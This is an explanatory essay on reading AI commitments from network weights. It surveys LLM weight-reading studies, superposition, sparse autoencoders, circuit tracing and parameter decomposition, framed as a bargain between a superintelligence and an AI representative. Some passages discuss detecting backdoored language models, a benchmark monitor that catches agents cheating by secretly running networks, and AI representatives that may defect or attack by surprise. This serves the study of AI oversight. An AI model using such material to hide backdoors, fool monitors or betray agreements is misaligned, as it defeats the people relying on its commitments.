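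Each network implements a small state machine, which is a list of states with an action for each and a rule for moving between them. Tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move, needs two states. Grim, which cooperates until the opponent defects once and then defects forever, also needs two. These policies are simple conditional commitments because they fix a response to every possible sequence of the opponent's moves.

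Crayton made the networks in three ways. Some came straight from a compiler, which leaves the structure of the machine visible in the weights. Others were compiled networks with their neurons reordered, rescaled and padded to hide that structure. The rest came from ordinary training. A mid-size open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek read the weights. It had no tools and gave one reply per question.

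In one task the model had to report the network's action at the start of the game and after every sequence of up to three opponent moves, fifteen histories in total. It got all fifteen right in 34 of 36 replies, which random guessing would do about once in 33,000 tries. The other two replies gave the right actions shifted by one position. The model was also right in all six replies about networks whose weights Crayton had shuffled, so it can't simply have been recognising familiar strategies. Crayton calls this simulation, which counts as running the network under the distinction above.

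In another task the model had to write down the state machine itself. Crayton compared each answer with the network on every sequence of up to ten opponent moves, more than 2,000 histories. The two agreed on every sequence in 62 of 66 replies, and in 61 of those the machine matched the target exactly, apart from the numbering of the states. One of the failed replies proposed 36 states for a two-state machine. All 18 replies about trained networks were correct.

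Crayton computed 22 summary statistics, but their values were the same for tit-for-tat, grim and a shuffled network. The difference between the first two matters greatly in a bargain, because tit-for-tat forgives a defection and grim never does. A small number of behavioural tests would not have been enough either. A simple search that knew the number of states and could test the network's behaviour recovered five of eight machines after 16 tests, and needed 256 to recover all eight. Crayton treats this result as a minimum for what behavioural testing can achieve, because better methods exist for learning a machine from its behaviour.

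So the model did recover rules, but it may have done so by simulating the network many times. With a small state machine, it is hard to tell this apart from reading the rules directly from the weights. A reader can work out the action in one state, follow each possible opponent move to the next state, and stop when no new states turn up. This search is short, and its result covers histories of any length. A representative that negotiates in ordinary language would have no such short list of states.

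The model did far worse at finding a fault. Crayton took networks that played optimally against a described population of opponents and changed each network's action in one state, which altered two of its 1,218 weights. The model had to repair the network and give the shortest sequence of opponent moves that made the faulty network play wrongly. It repaired 4 of 18 networks and found the sequence for 5. It typically changed one weight when two needed changing. With clearer instructions, it changed two weights but repaired only 2 of 18 networks.

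Finding that sequence is what matters for the bargain, because the superintelligence wants to know under what circumstances the representative would break its promise. The model seemed to have the abilities it needed. It could recover a network's rule, and in a separate task it found an optimal policy in all 20 attempts when allowed to state the policy as a state machine. Comparing the rule with an optimal policy should have exposed the fault, but it usually didn't.

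### Naming what a network was trained for

Crayton was following up *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, a blog post from early November 2026 that drew wide attention. In it, Rikiya Takehi and three co-authors at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) gave OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra the weights of small networks as rows of numbers and asked what each network had learned to do. Astra named the game for all four game-playing networks, each with 17,253 weights. It also named the shape that each of three image generators draws, although it sketched outlines and the generators draw filled shapes.

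The largest networks Astra successfully read from weights alone were three language models of 7.2 million weights each, without their input and output layers. It identified the language of the training text in all six attempts. It also found which attention heads (the components that move information from one position in a text to another) copy earlier text. Takehi and co-authors then had Astra repair and write networks. One network drove a simulated car into a ramp, where the car stalled. After Astra changed 3.5% of the network's weights, the car succeeded in all 1,024 trials.

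Astra failed at a question about behaviour when it had only the weights. Given two versions of a language model with 270 million weights, it had to decide which one was sycophantic, meaning inclined to agree with whatever the user suggests. It was wrong in all four attempts. When it could write prompts and see each model's attention patterns, it got all three pairs right. Attention patterns are activations, so this success came from inspecting the models, not from reading their weights.

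*Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) repeated the study with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, mostly on newly trained networks. Kundu fixed the grading rules in advance and asked most questions three to five times per network. Claude recognised all ten untrained networks as untrained, but on the trained ones it often gave the answer one would expect before looking at the weights. The right-hand column below includes attempts on copies with reordered neurons.

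| Question | Correct | Answers that followed expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Which Atari game? | 14 of 20 | no single default |
| Which control task? | 13 of 40 | the benchmark matching the network's shape, 47 of 56 |
| What does the image generator draw? | 9 of 15 | handwritten digits, 11 of 21 |
| Which language was the training text in? | 5 of 15 | English, 15 of 15 |

For the control tasks, Kundu padded all four networks to eight inputs and four outputs so that their shape would not reveal the task. This happens to be the shape used for LunarLander, a standard task about landing a spacecraft, and Claude answered "LunarLander" in 26 of 28 attempts. On the networks trained to balance a pole, Claude identified a pattern in the weights that was evidence against LunarLander, but found another explanation for it every time. In a second design with a different shape, all seven answers that mentioned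 unused inputs were correct and the other 21 were wrong.

Even the correct Atari answers relied only partly on the weights. The networks received the console's 128 bytes of memory as input. Claude picked out the bytes with unusually large weights and then recalled, from published annotations, that one of them stores the position of the ball in Breakout. Kundu counts the first step as weight reading and the second as recall, but under the stricter definition used here, the first step is measurement rather than weight reading.

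The language-model experiment had a mixed result. Claude answered "English" every time, but it also included the main copying head in all 15 of its lists. It found this head by multiplying weight matrices to work out what each head attends to and what it passes on, which counts as reading one component, though not the whole network.

Claude also did better than Astra on sycophancy, choosing correctly in all six attempts from the weights alone. It calculated how strongly the later heads of each model would copy an answer label, such as "B", from the prompt to the output. This is encouraging because sycophancy is a conditional disposition that appears only when the user suggests something. But the test was easy. Claude knew that exactly one model in each pair was sycophantic, and there were only three pairs. About half of the training data used answer labels, which made the copying unusually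 visible in the weights. Kundu had also given Claude the input layer and vocabulary, which Astra may have lacked.

Kundu then checked the attention heads that Claude had named as the source of the behaviour. The heads Claude named from the weights alone failed the check in all six cases, and those it named after seeing attention patterns passed in all six. However, the check measured where a head attends, while Claude's claim from the weights was about what the head copies.

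In the repair experiments, Claude came closer to stating what a trained network would do in general. It worked out that one network, with 4,547 weights, always pushes a car to the right, because its output layer favours that action whatever the input. It said that another network holds a spacecraft's vertical speed at zero and barely responds to altitude. Kundu confirmed that this network's output was about 14 times as sensitive to a unit of speed as to a unit of height. Claude also had the source code of each task and a recording of one attempt, so these diagnoses did not come from the weights alone. Most of its repairs did not build on the diagnoses. In nine out of ten cases, it switched off the trained neurons and wrote in a standard controller that it knew.

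### Recall

Ahmed (2026) argues in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* that an LLM's ability to reason about weights is largely recall. Ahmed gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of image classifiers, about 125,000 numbers each, but no tools or class names. Claude was good at local arithmetic. When Ahmed stopped training after three updates, Claude inferred from the weights that there had been about three.

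Claude was much less reliable about meaning. One network had learned to classify CIFAR-10, a well-known collection of small photographs in ten classes, four of vehicles and six of animals. Claude named the collection and found the split between vehicles and animals in the output weights. Ahmed then moved the vehicles to different output positions. Claude found the split in its new place, but it named the classes according to the standard order, and all nine of its interpretations of class pairs were wrong. For example, it described automobiles and trucks as deer and horses.

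Another network sorted satellite images into types of land with 99.57% accuracy, but Claude mistook it for a classifier of animal photographs. Claude correctly noticed a component that responds to dark green and favours one output, but it labelled that output "frog" when it was trees.

Most of Ahmed's results come from single attempts. Ahmed also never asked Claude to compute the output for a given input, which would have tested whether it could follow a calculation through the layers. It may be impossible to follow 125,000 weights by hand in one reply. So the study doesn't establish that Claude cannot trace a network, but it does show how a reader can identify a network's structure correctly and still misinterpret what it means. In a bargain, a reader could make the same mistake by finding the part of the representative that responds to broken treaties and assuming that it retaliates, since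 most agents would.

### Turning a network back into a program

Recall cannot explain every result. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) at the Alan Turing Institute asked Astra to write a network that plays Breakout. They then gave the network's 20,486 weights to Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 separately and asked each to translate the network into Python code. The instructions allowed the models to analyse the weights but not to run any layer on an input or simulate the game.

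Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states that Goworek and colleagues tested. Both models also identified that the network tracks only the ball, not the bricks. They could still produce a matching program without any information about the game. Producing such a program is reading in the full sense, because the program also gives the network's move in untested states.

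It worked because Astra had designed the network as a program. Only 815 of the weights were non-zero, and only 6 of the 32 neurons in the first layer did anything. Ordinary training leaves nearly all weights non-zero and spreads the computation among them.

Goworek and colleagues got weaker results on trained networks. Astra and Claude each named the game correctly in 12 out of 12 attempts, and did no better than chance on shuffled weights, but people can often see the answer too by drawing a heatmap of the first layer. Each input in these networks corresponds to a square on the board and a type of object, so large weights mark the places where that object mattered during training.

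Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three games of their own to test whether Astra could infer more than a game's layout. The first was a version of Whac-A-Mole. In each of three attempts, Astra found all nine holes and named the game, but it wrongly concluded that the player hits a mole by stepping on it. The player has to walk to the mole and then choose the action that normally means "do nothing". In the second game, an asteroid falls towards a spaceship that shoots at it, and Astra never identified where the shots came from. In one of three attempts at the third game, Astra inferred that "up" and "down" must fire shots, because those actions had strong weights although the player never left the middle row. It missed this in the other two attempts.

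So Astra could usually tell where things were but not what an action did, which it would need to know to read a promise about actions. The Breakout result does suggest that humans could make their representative legible by having it written as a program in weights rather than trained. At present, this would make the representative much less capable. When Goworek and colleagues asked Astra to write a network that recognises handwritten digits, a task with no obvious program behind it, its networks were right about 50% of the time, compared with 97% when the same architecture is trained.

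### Suspicion without an explanation

A superintelligence might not need to understand the representative if it could tell a trustworthy network from a treacherous one. Goworek and colleagues tested this on pairs of language models with 190 million weights each. One model in each pair had a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger. Here, a certain word made the model produce gibberish. Astra could open the weight files but could not run code.

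It picked the right model in all ten attempts when the poisoned examples had been present throughout training. When they came only at the end, it was right in seven out of ten, which could easily be luck. It also identified which of two small add-ons to a language model was malicious in 23 of 32 cases. It never found the trigger word or described the harmful behaviour. Its evidence was usually that certain weights looked more heavily trained than they should have been.

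In a similar test, Kabra and colleagues trained their reader to answer questions about harmless abnormalities in toy networks, such as neurons that never activate, and then used its answers to score how suspicious each network looked. The table compares these scores with a statistic that Kabra and colleagues designed by hand. Each number is the probability that a network with a backdoor gets a higher score than a clean one, so 0.5 is chance.

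| Type of backdoor | Hand-made statistic | Trained reader |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Trained to evade such statistics | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Fifty times weaker | 0.45 | 0.77 |
| Bypassing most of the attention pathway | 0.52 | 0.74 |

The reader is more consistent than the statistic, but Kabra and colleagues say that it still detects statistical traces of backdoors rather than the backdoors themselves. When they started from the reader that had learned to simulate networks, the overall score fell from 0.81 to 0.73, so that earlier training evidently did little to help it detect backdoors.

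Readings this accurate could still support a bargain. On standard backdoors, one setting of the reader caught 94% of the affected networks and wrongly flagged 20% of the clean ones. Suppose that every representative that would defect had such a backdoor, and that the superintelligence cooperated only with those that weren't flagged. It would then cooperate with 80% of cooperators and 6% of defectors. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the representative would do better by cooperating, since its expected payoff would be 2.4 (3 × 0.80) rather than 1.24 (1 + 4 × 0.06). The first assumption is weak, because a representative may intend to defect in some situations without anyone having planted a backdoor, and its weights may then look normal.

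Alvi and Arróyave (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming for Materials Science*, are the most sceptical about reading weights. They had good results when language models wrote small networks to predict the properties of alloys and crystals, but not when the models had to read or edit trained networks. In one test, a language model had to find the one input that had leaked the answer during training, in a network with 51 unnamed inputs and about 2,750 weights. In another, the language model had to correct a trained network's predictions. It rescaled the output layer, and did the same when Alvi and Arróyave had shuffled the weights, so its correction did not depend on what the network had learned. Across these experiments, they found no case in which a language model found anything in trained weights that a simple statistic had missed.

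Their networks predict a single number from unnamed inputs, which gives a reader fewer clues than a game does. The result is still a good reason to check, for any claimed reading, whether a one-line calculation would have given the same answer. Crayton's state machines pass that test because the statistics could not distinguish tit-for-tat from grim.

### Making sure that nobody runs the network

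An agent with access to Python could run a network and present the result as reading. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) is a benchmark of 42 tasks that guards against this. A monitor tracks the agent's arithmetic and raises an alarm if the agent multiplies activations by a weight matrix, applies a step such as max(0, …), and multiplies the result by another weight matrix. Limiting the amount of computation would not be enough, because some legitimate analyses of a weight matrix take more computation than running the network. The monitor allows agents to calculate bounds for a whole range of inputs, as in the toy network. In a trial with 29 scripted ways of cheating, the monitor caught 28 and the surrounding security blocked the other. The monitor raised no false alarms on 30 honest scripts.

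Ten of the tasks involve reading a network, such as naming what it was trained on, locating its copying heads or working out which concept a round of extra training taught it. They require finding a property or component of the network rather than its whole policy. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol scored 0.928 out of 1 on these tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.744 and DeepSeek's v4-flash scored 0.470. These scores are lower bounds because any run that raised an alarm counts as zero until a person has reviewed it.

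In a separate group of tasks, models must tell whether a network lacks a skill or has it but is blocked from using it. The three Claude models did about as well as random guessing, and GPT-6.1-sol did worse. This distinction would matter a great deal to a superintelligence trying to tell whether a representative cannot strike or could but so far has not.

### Sorting the results

| Result | Activity |
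|---|---|
| Kabra and colleagues: 99% accuracy in simulating toy transformers | Running |
| Crayton: actions after fifteen histories | Running |
| Crayton: state machines recovered | Reading, perhaps through repeated running |
| Takehi and co-authors, Kundu, Ahmed: naming games, shapes and datasets | Mostly measuring, completed by recall |
| Takehi and co-authors, Kundu: copying heads | Reading of single components |
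| Takehi and co-authors, Kundu: sycophancy from attention patterns | Inspecting |
| Kundu: sycophancy from weights alone | Reading of single components |
| Goworek and colleagues: Breakout network turned into Python | Reading, of a network written as a program |
| Goworek and colleagues, Kabra and colleagues: finding backdoored models | Measuring |
| Alvi and Arróyave: trained materials networks | Nothing beyond measuring |
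| Marasini and colleagues: reading tasks | Measuring and reading of single components |

Only Crayton's state machines combine a trained network, a complete rule and a rule about how to treat another player. A success rate of 62 in 66 is about 94%. If the superintelligence predicted the representative with that accuracy, it would exceed the 71% needed with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, but not the 98% needed when a successful surprise attack is worth 100. The comparison is rough, since a reader can get part of a machine wrong and still predict the one move that matters. Crayton's networks also had just 1,218 weights and only had to respond to two possible moves. Crayton offers no evidence that the method would work on a network with a million weights.

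## Superposition: many features in few neurons

The six-weight network received the promise a and the record of breaches b on separate inputs, so anyone reading its weights knew what each input meant. A language model has to work out such facts from text, and its middle layers represent them as patterns across thousands of neurons. The model may have far more of these patterns than neurons, which would help explain why a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

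### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "this text is in French" or "the other side has broken a treaty". Networks usually seem to represent a feature as a direction, which is a list of numbers with one entry per neuron. If the feature is present with strength f, the layer's activations contain f times that list, and the contributions of different features add up:

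h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

Here h is the list of activations and each w is a direction. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) cites a well-known example from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives a list close to the one for "queen".

A later neuron reads a feature back by multiplying the activations by the feature's direction, entry by entry, and adding up the products. If all the directions are at right angles to each other, this gives exactly f. But a layer with n neurons can hold only n such directions. Superposition fits in more features by letting their directions overlap slightly. Reading one feature then also picks up a little of every overlapping feature that is present, which researchers call interference.

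Interference causes few errors when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two features share one neuron. One feature sets the neuron's activation to +1 and the other sets it to −1. Later neurons can distinguish the features by sign, unless both are present and cancel out. If each feature is independently present in 1% of inputs, they cancel in one of every 10,000 inputs on average. Both are misread when this happens, so sharing the neuron causes an average of 0.0002 misread features per input. Giving the neuron to one feature and dropping the other causes 0.01, fifty times as many.

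Elhage and colleagues showed that training alone can produce superposition. They trained small networks to compress five features of differing importance into two dimensions and then reproduce them. With dense features, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in the shape of a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues suggested that real networks may be "noisily simulating larger, highly sparse networks".

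### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose the representative stores three features in two neurons. Two of them are a and b, and the third, c, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how threatening the other side's latest message is. As in another example from Shi and colleagues, the directions are 120 degrees apart:

w_a = (1, 0)

w_b = (−0.5, 0.87)

w_c = (−0.5, −0.87)

Later neurons read each feature and turn negative results into zero. For the record of breaches, this works out as:

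reading of b = max(0, b − a/2 − c/2)

The readings of a and c follow the same pattern.

| a, b, c | Activations | Readings of a, b, c |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 |
| 0, 1, 0 | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0, 1, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 0.6, 0 | (0.7, 0.52) | 0.7, 0.1, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |

A feature present alone can be read exactly. When two are present at full strength, each reads as half strength. When all three are at full strength, the activations are the same as when none are present, so no method of reading them could tell the two cases apart.

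Suppose the network defects whenever its reading of b is above 0.25. Someone who found the three features but ignored interference would expect it to defect at b = 0.6. But if the superintelligence has bound itself, the reading is only 0.1 and the network cooperates. In that case, it defects only when b is above 0.75. A mildly threatening message, with c = 0.4, raises this threshold to 0.95, so threatening the network makes it more tolerant of broken treaties. This rule is an unintended side effect of storing three features in two neurons.

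### How many directions fit

Overlaps can be much smaller in a layer with thousands of neurons, and the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with the number of neurons. To see why, build each direction by flipping a coin for the sign of each of its n entries. The overlap between two such directions is then the average of n random signs, which is usually close to zero. The chance that it exceeds ε in size is at most 2e^(−nε²/2). Among N directions there are fewer than N²/2 pairs, so the expected number of pairs that overlap too much is below N²e^(−nε²/2). This is at most 1 as long as

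N ≤ e^(nε²/4)

If the expected number of bad pairs is below 1, some set of coin flips produces none. With 10,000 neurons and overlaps of at most 0.1, the formula allows e²⁵, or about 72 billion, directions. Doubling the number of neurons squares this figure.

A network can't use all of these directions at once, because interference from the features present adds up. With n neurons, the squared overlap between two random directions averages 1/n. If k other features are present at strength 1, the interference in a reading is typically about √(k/n), which is 0.1 for 100 features and 10,000 neurons. In the worst case, 100 overlaps of 0.1 could all have the same sign and add up to 10.

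Computing with features also takes more room than storing them. Shi and colleagues describe a 2024 result by Adler and Shavit about networks that combine features in pairs, with outputs such as "has bound itself AND has broken a treaty". If a network with a fixed number of layers must be able to compute any chosen list of such combinations, the maximum length of the list grows slightly more slowly than the square of the layer's width, which is roughly the number of weights in a layer. The network has to compute a conditional commitment, so the billions of directions available for storage overstate how complicated the commitment can be.

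### What has changed since 2022

Elhage and colleagues proposed superposition as an explanation for neurons that respond to unrelated things, but such neurons can also arise without it. If two features each have their own neuron, turning their perpendicular directions by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features, although the directions still don't overlap. Random starting weights can also put several features on one neuron, even when the network has neurons to spare. Evidence that real language models use superposition is therefore less direct than the toy results. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) provides some evidence. If overlaps cause much of a model's error, the error should fall in proportion to 1/width, which is an exponent of 1. The measured exponent in the open models it examined was 0.91. In its toy models, changing weight decay, a training setting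 that penalises large weights, changed the degree of superposition. The builders of a representative may therefore have some control over superposition, and they could also train the network to be sparse.

Some features span more than one direction. Engels and colleagues (2025) found that language models represent the days of the week and the months of the year as circles in two dimensions. A method that looks for single directions would break such a circle into pieces.

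Researchers have disputed whether networks learn to compute in superposition or only to store features that way. In 2025 Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to apply max(0, …) to 100 separate features, and it did better than one that handles 50 perfectly and ignores the rest. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) found that this advantage came from an accidental mixing of the features in the task and vanished without it. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then removed the mixing and penalised large errors more heavily. The new network did share its neurons, with each feature using five to seven neurons and each neuron serving ten to twelve features.

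Superposition affects weight reading most through the connections between features. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) point out in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that when two layers each store features in superposition, the weights that connect them are in superposition too. Even a reader who has found every feature correctly will see connections between unrelated features, such as the link from c to the reading of b in the example above. The reader can't simply ignore small connections, because real and accidental connections overlapped in size in one of their toy models and in an actual one-layer language model. Olah and colleagues describe all this as preliminary and low-confidence.

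### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to undo superposition in one layer's activations. They run the network on a large amount of text and record the activations. They then train the autoencoder, a second, small network, to rebuild each set of activations from a few directions, chosen from a long list that it learns at the same time. In a common version, it can use only the 64 directions that respond most strongly to each input. People or language models then label each direction based on the texts that activate it.

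The standard measure of success is the share of the variation in the activations that the autoencoder reproduces. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, show that this measure can be very misleading. In the middle layers of the ten models they tested, a single, easily reproduced direction accounts for 70% to 99.9% of the variation. For the open model Qwen-2.5-7B, their autoencoders reproduced 99.96% of all variation but missed 33% of the variation outside that direction. Across the models, the autoencoders missed between 12% and 33% of the variation outside it.

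The dominant direction also made the results unstable. Delisle and Tan ranked the learned features by how much the model's predictions worsened without them. In the worst-affected models, about 47 of the top 50 did not reappear when they retrained the autoencoder from a different starting point. To address this, they removed the dominant direction before training and added it back afterwards. In the affected models, between 73% and 99.5% of the top features then reappeared, though only 44% to 68% of all features were the same in both runs. The error outside the dominant direction fell by about a third for Qwen, which would bring it from 33% to about 22%, but by less than 5% for the other models.

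Longer lists of features may not close the gap. Engels and colleagues fitted a curve to the errors of autoencoders of different sizes on Google's Gemma 2 9B. As the autoencoders grow, the curve levels off with 18.6% of the variation unexplained. This is an extrapolation for one type of autoencoder and doesn't rule out better methods.

A label can also be wrong in specific cases. Chanin and colleagues found a feature in a smaller Gemma model that appeared to detect words beginning with S but did not activate on "short", because a separate feature for "short" activated instead. A reader who found a "broken treaty" feature could similarly miss some kinds of breach if those had features of their own.

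### Transcoders and circuit tracing

Unlike sparse autoencoders, which describe what a layer contains, transcoders describe what it does. A transcoder learns to predict the output of one of the network's blocks of neurons from the block's input, again using only a few features at a time. The connection between a feature in one block and a feature in a later one is then the product of how active the first feature is on this input and a fixed number that follows from the transcoders' weights. Transcoders can provide this extra information without losing accuracy. *DifFRACT* (2026) trained both kinds of tool on an image generator under matched conditions, and the transcoders did as well or slightly better in all six comparisons.

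Circuit tracing uses transcoders to follow a single input through the whole network. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the procedure:

1. Replace the blocks of neurons with transcoders.
2. Run the prompt and freeze the attention patterns and other non-linear steps at the values they take. The rest of the calculation is then a matter of multiplying and adding.
3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later feature and to the output.
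4. Delete the negligible links, and have experts interpret the graph that remains.

The transcoders' errors go into the graph as error nodes, which make the totals correct but have no interpretation. Ameisen and colleagues (2025) traced circuits in an 18-layer model using transcoders whose features can write to all later layers. Weighted by strength, 61% of the paths from input to output ran entirely through interpretable features, and the rest passed through error nodes. With ordinary transcoders of the same total size, only 37% ran entirely through interpretable features. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and judged that it gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

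A graph of this kind explains one answer to one prompt, so using it is inspecting rather than weight reading. It also takes the attention patterns as given, so it doesn't explain why the network attended to one part of the prompt rather than another. Olah and colleagues say they studied such graphs mainly to avoid the problem of interference weights. A superintelligence that wants to know the representative's whole policy can't avoid that problem this way.

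### Splitting the weights themselves

Parameter decomposition works on the weights directly. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits each weight matrix into a sum of simple pieces. Each piece responds to one direction in its input and writes one direction to its output. A matrix can have more pieces than it has rows or columns, which allows for superposition. A second network learns to predict which pieces matter for a given input, and training pushes it to select as few as possible.

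The remaining pieces must be removable in any combination, fully or partially, without changing the output. Otherwise, the method could create a separate piece for every training text and treat all the others as irrelevant, producing a giant lookup table that explains nothing. To enforce this requirement, training includes an adversarial search for the removals that change the output most.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a language model with 67 million weights, leaving out its input and output layers. They obtained about 10,000 active pieces. On average, 205 of them mattered at each position in a text. The table shows how well the model predicts text when it runs on the pieces. The last column gives the share of its original training that the unmodified model needed to perform equally well.

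| What the model runs on | Prediction error | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All the pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Irrelevant pieces weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with any importance | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

These figures may be better than they look. Bushnaq and colleagues note that replacing a single layer of GPT-4 with a sparse autoencoder of 16 million features gave only 10%. The more serious weakness is that an adversary can change the model's output by removing supposedly irrelevant pieces. The change was moderate after 20 steps of searching and drastic after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a good decomposition should withstand every such attack, because an adversary can always combine small amounts of interference from unused parts of the network, but they don't know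 how much resistance is enough.

In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) argue that the weights alone allow many different decompositions. Their method ties each piece of a matrix to a feature in the activations and requires the active pieces to reproduce that matrix's output, not just the model's final output. They tested it on single matrices from three models, the largest being Qwen-3-8B, with about 8 billion weights. They gave a language model four texts that activate one piece and one text that activates another, and asked it to pick the odd one out. On Qwen, it chose correctly 57% of the time for pieces found by their method and 22% for pieces found by the method of Bushnaq and colleagues, compared with 20% for guessing.

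Cao and colleagues also decomposed all 72 matrices of GPT-2 small, an early language model, into 442,368 pieces. They found pieces for most steps of a known mechanism that completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to". Removing two of these pieces largely suppressed the step that keeps the model from repeating "John". Their main tests measure whether pieces make sense and allow precise edits, but don't measure how much of the model's behaviour the pieces account for together.

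### Packing is not encryption

None of these methods yet gives a complete account of even a small language model. But superposition might not protect the representative's policy from a superintelligence.

A commitment to punish broken treaties probably wouldn't sit in one neuron that a reader could find. Gurnee and colleagues (2023) found neurons that detect French text. Removing one of them raised the error of a model with 70 million weights by 8%, but the increase was only 0.2% in a model with 6.9 billion weights. Separating real connections between features from accidental ones also takes a lot of computation, because the rigorous methods have to consider every pair of features. With 10 million features, there are about 10¹⁴ ordered pairs. Olah and colleagues worry that they may eventually need billions of features, which would mean at least 10¹⁸ pairs.

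The accidental connections are hard to ignore when predicting a bargain, because the representative's action depends on all of its weights, including these connections, and a small amount of interference can decide a close choice. Olah and colleagues do think it likely that research on alignment can mostly ignore them, since they are noise that does nothing to improve the network's performance.

To estimate how often interference would cause a wrong prediction, suppose the representative defects when its reading of b is above 0.5, and that without interference these readings would be spread evenly between 0 and 1. Suppose also that the interference is normally distributed with a typical size of 0.1, as in the layer with 10,000 neurons. A reader who ignores it would then predict the wrong action about 8% of the time. The resulting accuracy of 92% is above the 71% threshold for the usual payoffs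 but below the 98% threshold for very profitable surprise attacks. The real error rate could be higher, because a decision passes through many layers, or lower, because later neurons filter out some of the noise.

But the superintelligence can take the interference into account. The representative's later layers unpack its features using weights that the superintelligence also has, whereas someone intercepting an encrypted message lacks the key. The only information nobody can recover is what the layer has lost, as when a, b and c are all 1 and the activations are zero. The later layers then receive the same zeros as when no feature is present, so they respond in the same way. The superintelligence therefore predicts the right action even if it can't tell the two cases apart. If the lost information reaches the later layers by another route, the superintelligence can follow that route too.

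The superintelligence also doesn't need features that humans can name. In the three-feature example, the network defects when b − a/2 − c/2 is above 0.25. This rule is exact and covers every input, whatever we call the three quantities. The instability of sparse autoencoders is a problem for researchers who want to know which concepts a network uses, but two different lists of features can predict its behaviour equally well. Delisle and Tan cite Gerasimov and colleagues (2026), who found that individual features often change between training runs while the spaces they span mostly stay the same.

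Engels and colleagues could predict fairly accurately, from the activations alone, how large an autoencoder's error would be on a given input. A superintelligence could therefore use a simplified account of the representative where it expects small errors, and run its copy of the representative where it expects large ones.

It would still need a simplified account for all the inputs it never runs. The exact rule in the example has three terms, but a rule for a network with millions of features could have millions of terms in every reading. Leaving most of them out is risky when nearly every feature interferes slightly with every other. For example, the pieces that Bushnaq and colleagues found reproduce the model well when all of them are present, but much less well when only the important ones are kept.

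So superposition does not hide a commitment from a reader who has the weights, but it does make an exact general rule very long and a short one slightly wrong. A superintelligence must therefore either do the extra computation or accept some errors.

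## Scale: from a thousand weights to a trillion

Crayton's state machines had 1,218 weights, while a representative built like today's largest models could have a trillion. A larger network has more numbers to read. Its weights also interact in more ways, and it can take in longer and more varied messages, so its behaviour could differ in more situations.

As a network gets wider, the number of paths through it grows much faster than the number of weights. In a network whose layers all have the same width, doubling the width roughly quadruples the number of weights, because every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer. A path from input to output passes through one neuron in each layer, so with ten layers the same doubling multiplies the number of paths by 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

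The max(0, …) step adds another kind of complexity because each neuron can be either on, passing its value along, or off, giving zero. Once we know which neurons are on, the rest is simple algebra. The six-weight network has two neurons of this kind, so it has four possible on-off patterns. With a = 1, only two matter, one for b below a third and one for b above it. A network with 300 neurons has 2³⁰⁰ possible patterns, or about 10⁹⁰, although many may never occur.

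The number of possible messages is even larger. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible messages of 1,000 tokens. A reader could conceivably go through a trillion weights one by one, but not all the patterns or messages.

### Reading by hand and with a calculator

In *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) measured how the number of weights in a network affects how well a model can read them. They trained networks to predict whether simulated patients would die within a month of bleeding around the brain. Most of the networks had 20 inputs, ten of which were invented laboratory values, so medical knowledge couldn't help with those ten. In some networks the risk rose once one laboratory value passed a threshold, and in others only when two values were both high (an interaction). GPT-6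 Astra received the weights as text, without tools, and had to write a short formula that imitated the network. Liu and Yang counted a relationship as found if the formula had it in the right direction and at least half as strong as in the network.

| Weights | Threshold found | Interaction found |
|---|---|---|
| 353 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| 1,217 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 3,457 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

The decline is steeper than it appears from these counts. For the interaction networks with 3,457 weights, Astra's formulas captured only 33% to 39% of the variation in the output. For one network of that size with no planted relationship, the formula did worse than always guessing the average.

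Astra's unsuccessful replies explain what went wrong. It couldn't do all the calculations it had planned, so it worked out how the output changes around one typical patient, aged 60 with middling laboratory values, and assumed that the same trend holds for everyone. The trend was right for that patient, but the formula failed for very different ones. A reader could make the same mistake by finding out how the representative responds to minor breaches in an ordinary negotiation and assuming that its response grows in proportion when the breach is an act of war.

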